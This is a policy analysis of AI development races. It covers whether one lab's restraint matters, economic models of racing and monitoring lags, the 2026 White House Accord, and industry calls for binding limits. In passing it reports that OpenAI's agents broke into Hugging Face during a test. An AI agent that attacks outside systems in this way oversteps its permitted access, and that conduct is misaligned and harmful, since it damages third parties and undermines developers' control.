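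Registration can also make the search easier. If every honest developer declared the sites it used, inspectors would have fewer of the world's large data centres left to check. The revoked American order came closest to this by covering large computing clusters, though its threshold was about ten times the size of the site in the example. New York asks for office addresses, which are little help in finding chips.

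A clear duty to register would also make it easier for employees to report their employer. An employee who knows that the company trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and never registered could report those two facts, which officials can check, without having to persuade them of a technical judgment that the model is dangerous. Infobae reports that New York's office will also take reports of suspected incidents from the public, which could alert it to a developer missing from its list.

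If the European Commission discovers a model with systemic risk that nobody has reported, it can designate the model itself and add it to the list. New York's list will name only developers that have filed, so readers won't be able to tell a company that illegally failed to file from one that is exempt unless the office also announces whom it has penalised.

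## What one developer's restraint achieves while others continue

A registry can show who is building advanced AI, but it doesn't slow anybody down. People who believe the alarming risk claims often want a developer to slow down or stop, and a common reply is that this would be pointless because others would carry on. That reply is itself a claim about risk, and how far it is right depends on how many developers hold back and whether they have a choice.

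### Three kinds of restraint

*Unilateral restraint* means that one developer slows or stops while the others remain free to continue. In a *voluntary agreement*, several developers promise to hold back, but no law requires it and any of them can leave. A *common rule* is a limit that binds every developer.

Anthropic says it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. If Google and OpenAI promised to wait too, this unilateral restraint would become a voluntary agreement among the three. If Congress required the wait, it would be a common rule for American developers. It would still be unilateral restraint by the United States, because Chinese developers could go on as before.

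What a developer holds back also matters. OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, so nobody outside the company could misuse it. But a developer can withhold a model from customers and still use it to build the next one, so holding back a release doesn't necessarily slow research.

### The argument that one developer's restraint is futile

The argument has three premises:

1. If one developer slows down, the others carry on as before.
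2. The developer that slows down falls behind and loses its influence over the industry.
3. The danger comes from whoever continues, so it is as large as ever.

The conclusion is that the developer gives up its position and nobody is any safer.

When one developer holds back, its rivals could slow down because they feel less pressure, or speed up because the lead now looks easier to take. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that rivals also copy good practices, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". Much of this happens through hiring. When recruits say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi likes the idea but worries that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic will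 name such a practice whether or not it influenced them.

The clearest example of one developer copying another is OpenAI's promise to admit embedded evaluators, which came within hours of Anthropic's. This is weak evidence that a rival would also copy a slowdown, because a company that admits evaluators gives up some privacy and staff time, whereas one that slows down could lose the lead.

The claim about lost influence is stronger for a long pause than a short one. A developer six weeks late would still have customers, recruits and a say in Washington, but one that stopped for good would probably lose most of them. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also thinks the leading company can do the most to move the others towards safer practice, though he concedes in a footnote that a company in second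 place can do it too. He runs a company near the front, so he has an interest in believing that being there is useful.

The claim that the danger stays the same is the weakest of the three, because some harms come from one developer's own systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. If OpenAI hadn't run that test, its agents wouldn't have carried out the attack, whatever Google or Anthropic was doing.

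Restraint does less about dangers that arise as soon as anybody builds a system with a certain ability, such as designing a new pathogen. One developer can then only buy time. Suppose the leader is *g* months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for *d* months, while the rival keeps its pace. The first system with that ability arrives later by

delay = the smaller of *d* and *g*

If the leading developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six weeks, the system arrives six weeks later. If it pauses for a year, the system arrives only three months later, because the rival builds it first. A pause by a developer in second place does not delay the system's arrival.

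Developers that publish their weights limit the delay further, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once others have copied it. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so Amodei's estimate of the American lead over China gives a rough idea of how soon open-weight models follow. He says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). By that estimate, if every American company stopped, a Chinese developer that kept its pace would match them within about a year. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger. Catching up might also take longer during a pause, because a follower that learns from American models would have less to learn from.

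### Gan's model of a race between laboratories

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model to work out how much one laboratory's restraint would achieve. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its computing to use for making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A lab that puts half of its computing into capability research finishes the period in 18 months. A lab that puts in 25% finishes only about four months later, because research has diminishing returns and each lab's computing doubles every six months.

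Delay usually makes AI development safer, since researchers have more time to learn how to control each model before they build a stronger one. But it also exposes people to each dangerous model for longer, so it helps only if safety research is productive enough. In Gan's main case, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds.

The labs affect one another in two ways. A catastrophe at any of them wipes out the value of all three, which is a reason to slow down. One of them also wins a commercial prize, which is a reason to hurry. Lab *n*'s chance of winning is

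*pₙ* = e^(−κ*Tₙ*) ÷ (the sum of e^(−κ*T*) over all the labs)

where *T* is the month in which a lab finishes and κ measures how much a head start matters. Gan sets κ at 0.075. A lab that finishes a year before two level rivals then wins with a probability of 55%, instead of one in three.

Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard *H*, which corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−*H*). Let *V* be the amount by which *H* falls if all *N* labs take one more month. If only one lab takes the extra month, *H* falls by *V*/*N*, because each lab causes an equal part of the danger. The month costs that lab *r*, since later income is worth less, and κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* in lower odds of winning, where π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The lab accepts the delay if

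*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*

or, multiplying by *N*,

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

With three labs, *r* at 0.25% a month and π at one half, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule all the labs wait together, so nobody's odds of winning change and the whole reduction in danger counts. They would then accept a month's delay if *V* were at least 0.25%. A racing lab needs 33 times as much safety to accept the same delay, mostly because waiting alone lowers its odds of winning the prize.

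| Case | Share of computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One of the three slows to 0.06% | 35% at the two rivals | About 20 months for the rivals | 57% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
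| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The coordinated pace, 0.06%, is close to a full stop. If only one lab adopts it, the probability of catastrophe falls by 18 points, which Gan puts at 27% of the reduction under the common rule. A milder limit lowers the probability less, but one lab adopting it alone achieves a slightly larger share of the reduction that would follow if every lab were bound by it. If one lab cuts its research share to 10%, the probability falls to 68%. The same limit on all three labs would lower it to 52%, so the one lab achieves about 30% of the full reduction.

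Most of the 18-point reduction comes from the restrained lab cutting its own work. Racing produces a hazard of about 1.39, or 0.46 for each lab. If one lab almost stops and the others don't react, the total falls to about 0.94, which corresponds to a probability of 61%. The rivals' cut from 50% to 35% accounts for only the last four points and delays them by two months.

Gan's model assumes that each lab causes a third of the danger. A critic who thinks the danger depends only on how fast the remaining labs go would expect a much smaller benefit from one lab's restraint. If all the labs spent 35% on research, the probability in the model would be about 71%.

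One lab's share of the danger also shrinks as the number of labs grows. Gan calculates the effect of one lab's restraint only for a field of three labs, but the same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for larger or smaller fields if rivals keep their pace.

| Number of labs | All race | One almost stops and the others don't react |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 53% | 33% |
| Three | 75% | 61% |
| Four | 81% | 72% |
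| Five | 81% | 74% |

When one of *N* labs slows slightly, its rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. They slow too if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a lab is worth without it, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main case the prize is worth exactly three times what a lab is worth without it. That is the threshold for three labs, so if one slows slightly, the other two don't change their pace.

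### How much weight the numbers can bear

None of Gan's inputs is a measurement. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing on research, and chose κ to match. The 27% figure therefore comes from one invented scenario and is not a forecast about Anthropic or OpenAI.

Gan also ran the model with a 25% probability of catastrophe. In that case, a racing lab demands about seven times as much safety for a month's delay as the labs would jointly, instead of 33 times. A rule common to all three labs lowers the probability to 3.8%. If one lab almost stopped and the others kept their pace, the probability would be about 18%, so one lab's restraint would still achieve roughly a third of the reduction that the rule does.

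Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, which are too low for the model to work unless something else in it changes. Below about 12%, labs would spend more than half of their computing on research even if there were no prize, because waiting would remove too little danger to be worthwhile. The surveys asked a broader question, whereas Gan's probability assumes a full-speed takeoff. Even so, someone who thinks the danger is small can't rely on the 27% figure.

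The labs in the model also can't change pace partway through, so a lab can't slow down after seeing a rival do so. The common rule is the one that suits the labs best, so it doesn't account for harm to everyone else or what customers lose by waiting for better AI models.

### Whether rivals follow

In practice, people watch one another and react. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people and had them choose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Players who won or tied risked a setback, and their own risk rose the more often they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance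 of ending after each further round.

Both hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk didn't predict the choice. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, and found that players whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of choosing it themselves.

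The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. But that result was only just significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being ahead seems, if anything, to have made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely.

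If developers behave like these players, one developer's caution makes its rivals a little more cautious, which counts against the premise that others carry on as before. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers found the pattern only after their planned tests had failed, and the players were individuals in a two-player game. In addition, an Unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, whereas a developer that loses control of a powerful system could harm everybody.

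In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that rivals may have good reasons of their own to hold back. They describe the usual case for racing as a game between two rivals, in which each gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. Each rival scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, although both score higher if both hold back than if both race. They object that this ranking understates the dangers of racing and may exaggerate what the winner gains.

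*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes the danger in a game between two states and puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%. To combine the two papers, suppose each side that races adds a separate 15% chance of a catastrophe that wipes out both sides' gains and leaves each with a further loss.

| Further cost of a catastrophe | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Best choice |
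|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 0 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 10 | 3 | 1.9 | −1.3 | −1.5 | Do what the other does |
| 20 | 3 | 0.4 | −4.1 | −3 | Hold back, whatever the other does |

In the middle row, each side races only because it fears the other will, so one side's restraint can change the outcome. In the bottom row, holding back makes sense even if the rival races, since a second racer would nearly double the risk. Gan's labs are in the top row. A catastrophe leaves them with nothing, but they lose nothing beyond that. A chief executive who counts the lives lost, perhaps including his own, has more to lose than his company does.

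The detailed version by Roussel and colleagues has a less hopeful result for close races, where the two sides are most tempted to rush. A clear leader may pause, but the side behind may then see a chance to overtake. If the leading American companies are only a few months apart, they are near the hardest case, a level race, though the model is about states, not companies.

Racing also makes sense only if the other side is likely to race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues quote critics who point to Alibaba's plan for superintelligence, with investment of over $53 billion, but one company's plan does not establish what a government intends. Dung is an author of all three papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than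 agreement among three separate teams. Some of Roussel's co-authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence.

### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its standing pledge to pause. Anyone could compare the old policy with the new one, but nobody outside the company could stop the change, because a developer can withdraw a promise it made to itself.

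The promises and pauses that followed were harder to check.

| Step | Kind of restraint | Could outsiders confirm it? | Did rivals respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's September essay on pacing AI | A call for joint action, with a unilateral promise of embedded evaluators | Yes, once the evaluators had started work | OpenAI matched the promise; the heads of Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the general direction |
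| OpenAI's pause in training and testing its most capable models (September) | Unilateral | Hardly; they had mainly OpenAI's word | No company is known to have paused because of it |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (29 September) | Voluntary agreement on controls and audits | In part; a company can name its auditor but needn't publish the results | Six companies signed together |
| Anthropic's delay of its next model (announced 30 November) | Unilateral | Only the embedded evaluators might be able to | None known by early December |

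OpenAI paused for safety and security work after its agents had caused a series of incidents. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company later cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards. In Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), its leaders also say the decision was hard to make without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Outsiders can't easily measure that disadvantage. OpenAI cancelled one release but had a new flagship on sale by mid-November, so the pause doesn't seem to have set it back far.

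Amodei says that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. He says that no security incident prompted the delay and that it could last longer. ANI's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that the company also moved more than 100 additional employees into safety and security work. Outsiders can check a delay only against the original date, which here comes from the same announcement. A six-week delay in pretraining also doesn't necessarily mean six weeks less research, because the company can use the chips for experiments in the meantime.

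Some critics contrasted Anthropic's caution with Google's release of four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic didn't announce its delay until 12 days after the last release, so the releases aren't evidence of how Google responds to restraint by Anthropic. They do show that Google kept selling new models after OpenAI's pause in September. But Google had probably trained most of them before the pause, so they are weak evidence about whether it slowed its research.

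### The White House Accord

The Accord is the nearest thing so far to an agreement among American developers. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Gan lists four layers that each company is supposed to put in place:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
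- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent board committee that oversees the results.

The Accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Trump has encouraged "self-policing" in the industry. However, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House task force on superintelligence has given developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

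In Gan's model, audits could help without slowing the race. If audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing used for safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, slightly lower than the 57% when one lab stops almost entirely. Part of the benefit is lost because safer labs race harder, putting all of their remaining computing into research. The Accord doesn't require 25% or any other figure, so its effect could be much smaller.

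A voluntary agreement that did limit speed would be hard to keep. At the coordinated pace, another month's delay removes only 0.25% of the hazard, while a lab choosing for itself would accept the delay only if it removed at least 8.3%. Each signatory would therefore gain by speeding up again, especially if the others couldn't see it. Companies might also worry about competition law, which restricts what rivals may agree to. Gan notes that even the signatories' regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

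The federal government also reviews new models before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) treats this review as licensing in practice. It comes closer to a common rule, though it applies to release and not to training. As of mid-October, the administration had not published the framework behind the review, so the public couldn't tell which models it covered.

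### The calls for binding limits

By the end of November, developers were asking for legislation. On 30 November Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. He also wanted companies to be required to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a copy of an Axios article. The same day, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

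A lab can ask for a rule while continuing to race without being hypocritical. In Gan's model, each lab races if free to choose, but all of them do better under a rule that binds everyone. Still, a lab gives up little by asking. According to Axios, eleven weeks had passed since Amodei's first essay without a new law.

OpenAI's proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits, so it could become either a voluntary agreement or a common rule. It mainly measures models by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI published its own models' scores, but TechCrunch reported that they come from the company's internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders would therefore find it difficult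 to enforce a limit based on perplexity alone.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies get rules written in their favour. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan doesn't work for the many small custom models businesses use. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) likewise suggests that the companies may want to block new competitors.

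This objection is strongest against audits and risk assessments, which can cost a start-up almost as much as a large company. Lawmakers can exempt small firms, as New York does with its revenue test, though some small models are dangerous too. The objection is much weaker against a waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier. That rule mainly restricts the leading developers and gives the others time to catch up, so a leader trying to keep rivals out would have little reason to want it.

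Sacks could also be right that the rules would reduce competition and still be wrong that they would make people less safe. In Gan's model, two labs race far less intensely than three, so keeping a newcomer out lowers the danger. The model leaves out how much more customers would pay if they had fewer companies to choose from.

Freedom Bunker reports a different objection from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up. He argues that Amodei's plan would give officials the power to stop AI systems but includes no checks on those officials. A common rule has this disadvantage compared with unilateral restraint, which gives nobody power over anyone else. An unpublished licensing framework is a good example of what he fears. Public criteria and a right of appeal would address part of his objection.

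A legal duty can also be weak if companies can comply with its wording without serving its purpose. Zvi doubts that anyone can specify a risk report in a way that stops a determined company from gaming it. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law while keeping its own separate policy.

Three bills before Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. AP expects Democrats to have a better chance of passing AI rules when they take control of Congress next year, but still expects them to struggle because Trump is hostile to anything that might hinder the industry. In *United States*, a summary of current law, Tam contrasts voluntary federal measures with binding duties in four states,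 but none of the duties he lists limits the speed of development. For now, Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to Anthropic, which can drop it as it dropped its pledge to pause.

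## Whether voluntary restraint can hold when rivals' progress is hidden

Companies sometimes keep an agreement that no court would enforce, because each expects the others to notice a breach and respond. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The economists Fudenberg and Koh quote both remarks in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why such coordination is so hard.

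Whether voluntary restraint can hold depends partly on how long it takes to notice a breach. The *monitoring lag* is the time between when a developer makes progress and when others can observe it. A developer that secretly breaks an agreement gets at least that much of a head start before anyone can react.

### Two companies and a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work out how long a lag an agreement can survive. In their model, two companies can change speed at any time, from a full stop to top speed, whereas Gan's labs had to choose one pace and keep it. Safety research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe, but more slowly than a company can develop at top speed. If the more advanced company goes above the safe level, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

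A company *paces* if it develops exactly as fast as the safe level rises, and *races* if it develops at top speed. With a year of development at top speed as the unit of capability, the symbols are:

- *g*, the speed at which the safe level rises, as a fraction of top speed;
- α, the yearly rate at which a company's own racing raises its profits;
- β, the yearly rate at which its rival's racing lowers them (β is smaller than α);
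- *r*, the yearly rate at which the company discounts future profits;
- λ, the yearly rate of disaster while the leading company is above the safe level;
- *L*, the monitoring lag in years.

A company that races instead of pacing goes faster by 1 − *g*. If its rival races too, its profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) a year than if both had paced. If its rival keeps pacing, they grow faster by (1 − *g*)α. In both cases the price is the danger λ. Proposition 4 of the paper compares the danger with these two gains. When λ is the same at every height above the safe level, it comes to this:

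- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), joint pacing cannot hold at any lag. The companies earn more by racing even when both do it.
- If λ is at least (1 − *g*)α, joint pacing can hold at any lag. Racing doesn't pay even against a rival that never finds out.
- If λ is in between, joint pacing can hold only if *L* is no longer than a limit, *L*\*.

In the middle range, the threat of retaliation sustains the agreement. Each company paces until it sees the other breach the agreement, then races forever.

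### How long a lag an agreement can survive

A company that breaks the agreement benefits from its rival's restraint for *L* years, after which the rival races as well. The breach is worth

*B*(*L*) = 1/*a* − (1/*a* − 1/*b*) × e^(−*aL*)

in multiples of a year's current profit, where *a* = *r* − α + β*g* + λ and *b* = *r* − α + β + λ. If the rival noticed at once, the breach would be worth 1/*b*, and if it never noticed, 1/*a*. Keeping the agreement is worth *P* = 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)). The limit is the lag at which the two are equally good:

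*L*\* = (1/*a*) ln[(1/*a* − 1/*b*) ÷ (1/*a* − *P*)]

Suppose that α is 0.5, β is 0.3, *r* is 0.3 and *g* is 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for real AI companies. Restraint then fails at any lag if λ is below 0.10, and can hold at any lag if λ is 0.25 or more. With λ at 0.12, *a* is 0.07, *b* is 0.22 and *P* is 5, so

*L*\* = (1/0.07) × ln[(14.286 − 4.545) ÷ (14.286 − 5)] ≈ 0.68 years

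or about eight months. If the rival takes six months to notice, a breach is worth 4.88 years of current profit, slightly less than the 5 from keeping the agreement. If it takes a year, a breach is worth 5.20, so both companies would be tempted.

| Yearly rate of disaster (λ) | Chance of disaster in a year above the safe level | Longest lag at which joint pacing can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Below 10% | None |
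| 0.12 | 11% | 8 months |
| 0.15 | 14% | 22 months |
| 0.20 | 18% | 4.6 years |
| 0.25 or more | 22% or more | Any lag |

More danger makes the agreement easier to keep, because a company that cheats also risks its own future profits. In the model, both companies know the level of danger, λ. Real companies disagree about it, and one that privately thinks it is below 10% a year would race even if it had signed the agreement. Convincing rivals that the danger is real could therefore matter as much as monitoring them.

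Faster safety research has a large effect too. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while λ stays at 0.12, the limit rises from eight months to about six years, because a company that paces gives up less growth.

### How far the result applies to AI companies

No one seems to have measured the monitoring lag between AI developers. In the 2026 incidents, the public took between a few days and about eleven months to learn what had happened. Rivals may hear of progress sooner, through hiring and gossip, or later, because progress has no victim who might complain. With an eleven-month lag, the agreement in the example would fail at λ = 0.12 but could survive at λ = 0.15.

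A short lag makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh find that both companies racing is also a stable outcome at every lag, so a company that expects its rival to race may well race too. In one of their examples without any lag, a company with a small lead faces a rival that always races. The leader earns about 1.5% less if it slows down until the rival catches up than if it races from the start. This supports the companies' complaint that they lose by slowing down alone, though the loss in this example is small.

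The model also rests on the assumption that a company's new AI system earns nothing and endangers nobody until the company deploys it, at which point the rival sees it. If hidden systems carried risk, as the prototype behind the attack on Hugging Face did, a cheating company would face the danger before it earned anything extra, so an agreement could survive a longer lag. But a company can use a hidden system to speed up its own research, which makes cheating more attractive.

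Retaliation would also need to be less crude in practice than in the model, where each company eventually sees exactly how far the other had got and so never punishes an innocent rival. If companies relied on evidence as rough as outsiders' estimates of training compute and raced forever after any apparent breach, a false alarm could end an agreement that both were keeping. A milder response, such as speeding up until the rival explains itself, would be safer but deter less.

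The model assumes only two companies, which start at the same point and care only about profit. Companies that also cared about harm to everyone else would find restraint easier. Adding more companies would probably make it harder. Google and OpenAI might know enough about each other's progress to keep an agreement, but neither could be confident that a company as secretive as Safe Superintelligence was keeping it.

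### When faster monitoring backfires

A company can resume work after a pause, as OpenAI did in the autumn. *Racing to Ruin* models the case in which a company that stops can never start again. Its rival learns of the stop after a random delay, which averages 1/ω years, where ω is the yearly rate of detection. The danger comes from developing the technology and ends once both companies have stopped.

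In the example that Fudenberg and Koh work out, λ is constant and greater than α, so a company would want to stop if its rival did. The slowest monitoring that rules out an endless race is

ω̄ = *r*α ÷ (λ − α + β)

With *r* at 0.1, α at 0.5, β at 0.25 and λ at 1, this threshold is 1/15, or an average news delay of 15 years if the rates are yearly. If the average delay is shorter, both companies eventually stop in every stable outcome. If it is longer, they may both race until disaster comes, because neither gains by stopping first.

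The limit is as long as fifteen years because it assumes a λ of 1, which means a 63% chance of disaster in each year of racing. With λ at 0.6, the limit falls to seven years. As in the other paper, companies need to learn of rivals' progress sooner when the danger is lower.

When companies learn quickly what their rivals are doing, each is tempted to wait for the other to stop first, because the last to stop ends up slightly ahead. The faster they learn, the smaller that lead is and the sooner one of them stops.

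The temptation is worse if the companies don't trust each other. Suppose, with λ back at 1, that each thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and that an irrational rival would never stop. If news that one company has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years on average to reach the other, two rational companies might still both stop immediately, because waiting for proof would mean years of extra danger. If the news takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops and disaster is certain. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only if the news takes less than about seven months, because a rational rival would then follow soon enough.

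So better monitoring could make things worse before it makes them better. This is a reason to be cautious about half-measures, but a weak one for AI companies at present. The effect depends on very low trust and permanent stops, whereas developers' pauses in 2026 lasted weeks or months.

### Races in which knowledge adds to the danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had reached nearly the opposite conclusion several years earlier in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in a journal in 2016). In their model, the danger is usually greater when teams know more about one another's capabilities, and lowest when no team knows even its own.

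Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. It then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus *s*, since precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The *enmity* between teams, *e*, measures how bad a team finds a rival's success, from 0 (it doesn't mind) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

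If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses

*s* = Δ/*e*

where Δ is its lead over the second team, up to a maximum of 1. This is just enough corner-cutting to make it pointless for the second team to compete. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader takes only 30% of full precautions, and the chance of disaster is 70%. A close race is therefore very dangerous if the teams know that it is close.

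The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (*e* = 1), capability matters a lot (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity (*e* = 0.5), capability matters less (μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead doesn't know how much it would gain by cutting corners. But real developers know something about their own abilities, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. The effect of more knowledge there depends on the case. In the second row, teams are safer when they know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

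Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, explain why two states that learn each other's capabilities can end up either competing less or taking more risks. They compete less if they find that they are far apart, but both cut back sharply on safety if they find that they are close.

Which effect is larger depends on how decisive a small lead is. In the earlier model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that state *i* wins with probability

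e^(*mkᵢ*) ÷ (e^(*mkᵢ*) + e^(*mkⱼ*))

where *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, and *m* measures how decisive the race is. In one of their examples, shared knowledge is the more dangerous case only when *m* is above about 6. At that value, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%.

A lead in frontier AI doesn't look very decisive at the moment. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models of roughly equal ability, and neither has taken the whole market. That could change if one company automated its own research and pulled away. Companies that expect this may already behave as if a small lead were worth a great deal.

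### One choice or many

These older models differ from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* in how often a developer chooses. Each team or state decides once how much safety to give up and can't respond to a rival's decision, so knowing about rivals only helps it make that one choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies choose continuously, and each can punish the other for speeding up. Knowing about rivals makes the punishment quicker, and the prospect of quick punishment keeps the companies to their agreement.

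The two models also differ in what rivals need to know about each other. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn how able their rivals are, while companies in Fudenberg and Koh's start level and need to find out what their rivals have done since. An agreement might therefore work best if an evaluator confirmed that each company was keeping to the agreed pace without revealing how good its models were. Two companies that suspected they were close would then have less reason to cut corners, and each could still count on finding out if the other broke the agreement.

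AI developers train one model after another, so most of their decisions are better described as repeated choices. But the threat of retaliation deters a company only if it expects to be harmed by it. A company that believed its next AI model would settle the race for good would have little to fear from a rival's response a year later. The older analyses, which treat the race as a single choice, may describe that decision more accurately.

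Companies could also make cheating less tempting by sharing the prize. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) extend Armstrong and colleagues' model with a pledge that the winner will donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and the companies value a donated dollar 80% as much as one they keep, the chance of disaster falls from 42% to about 25% in the first row of the table, with capabilities known to everyone. Bova and colleagues also find that companies would rarely want to leave the pledge after learning one another's capabilities.

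This approach has the advantage that outsiders can see a company's profits more easily than its research. But the winner has to pay only after it has won, when it may be powerful enough to refuse.

### The missile gap

A company or government that says it can't slow down because a hidden rival may be ahead is relying on a claim that nobody can easily check. Americans heard a similar claim about the Soviet Union between 1957 and 1961, and they eventually learned whether it was true.

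In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched the first artificial satellites. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount. According to RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021), the American public came to believe in 1959 and 1960 that the Soviet Union had a dangerous and growing lead in deployed missiles, which people called the "missile gap".

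Officials had only a little secret evidence about Soviet missiles. A CIA history (1975) traces the missile gap controversy to a special intelligence estimate in 1957, which judged that the Soviet missile programme had extremely high priority. The history attributes the dispute to a major "information gap", which American intelligence closed only in late 1961 with help from spies, intercepted communications and photographs.

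Until then, American analysts relied on projections. In 1959, they estimated that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. In the spring of 1960, a group of analysts reported that they could find only one operational ICBM site, but the agencies kept disagreeing. In June 1961, the intelligence chiefs of the State Department, the Army and the Navy still set out their own positions (CIA, 1961).

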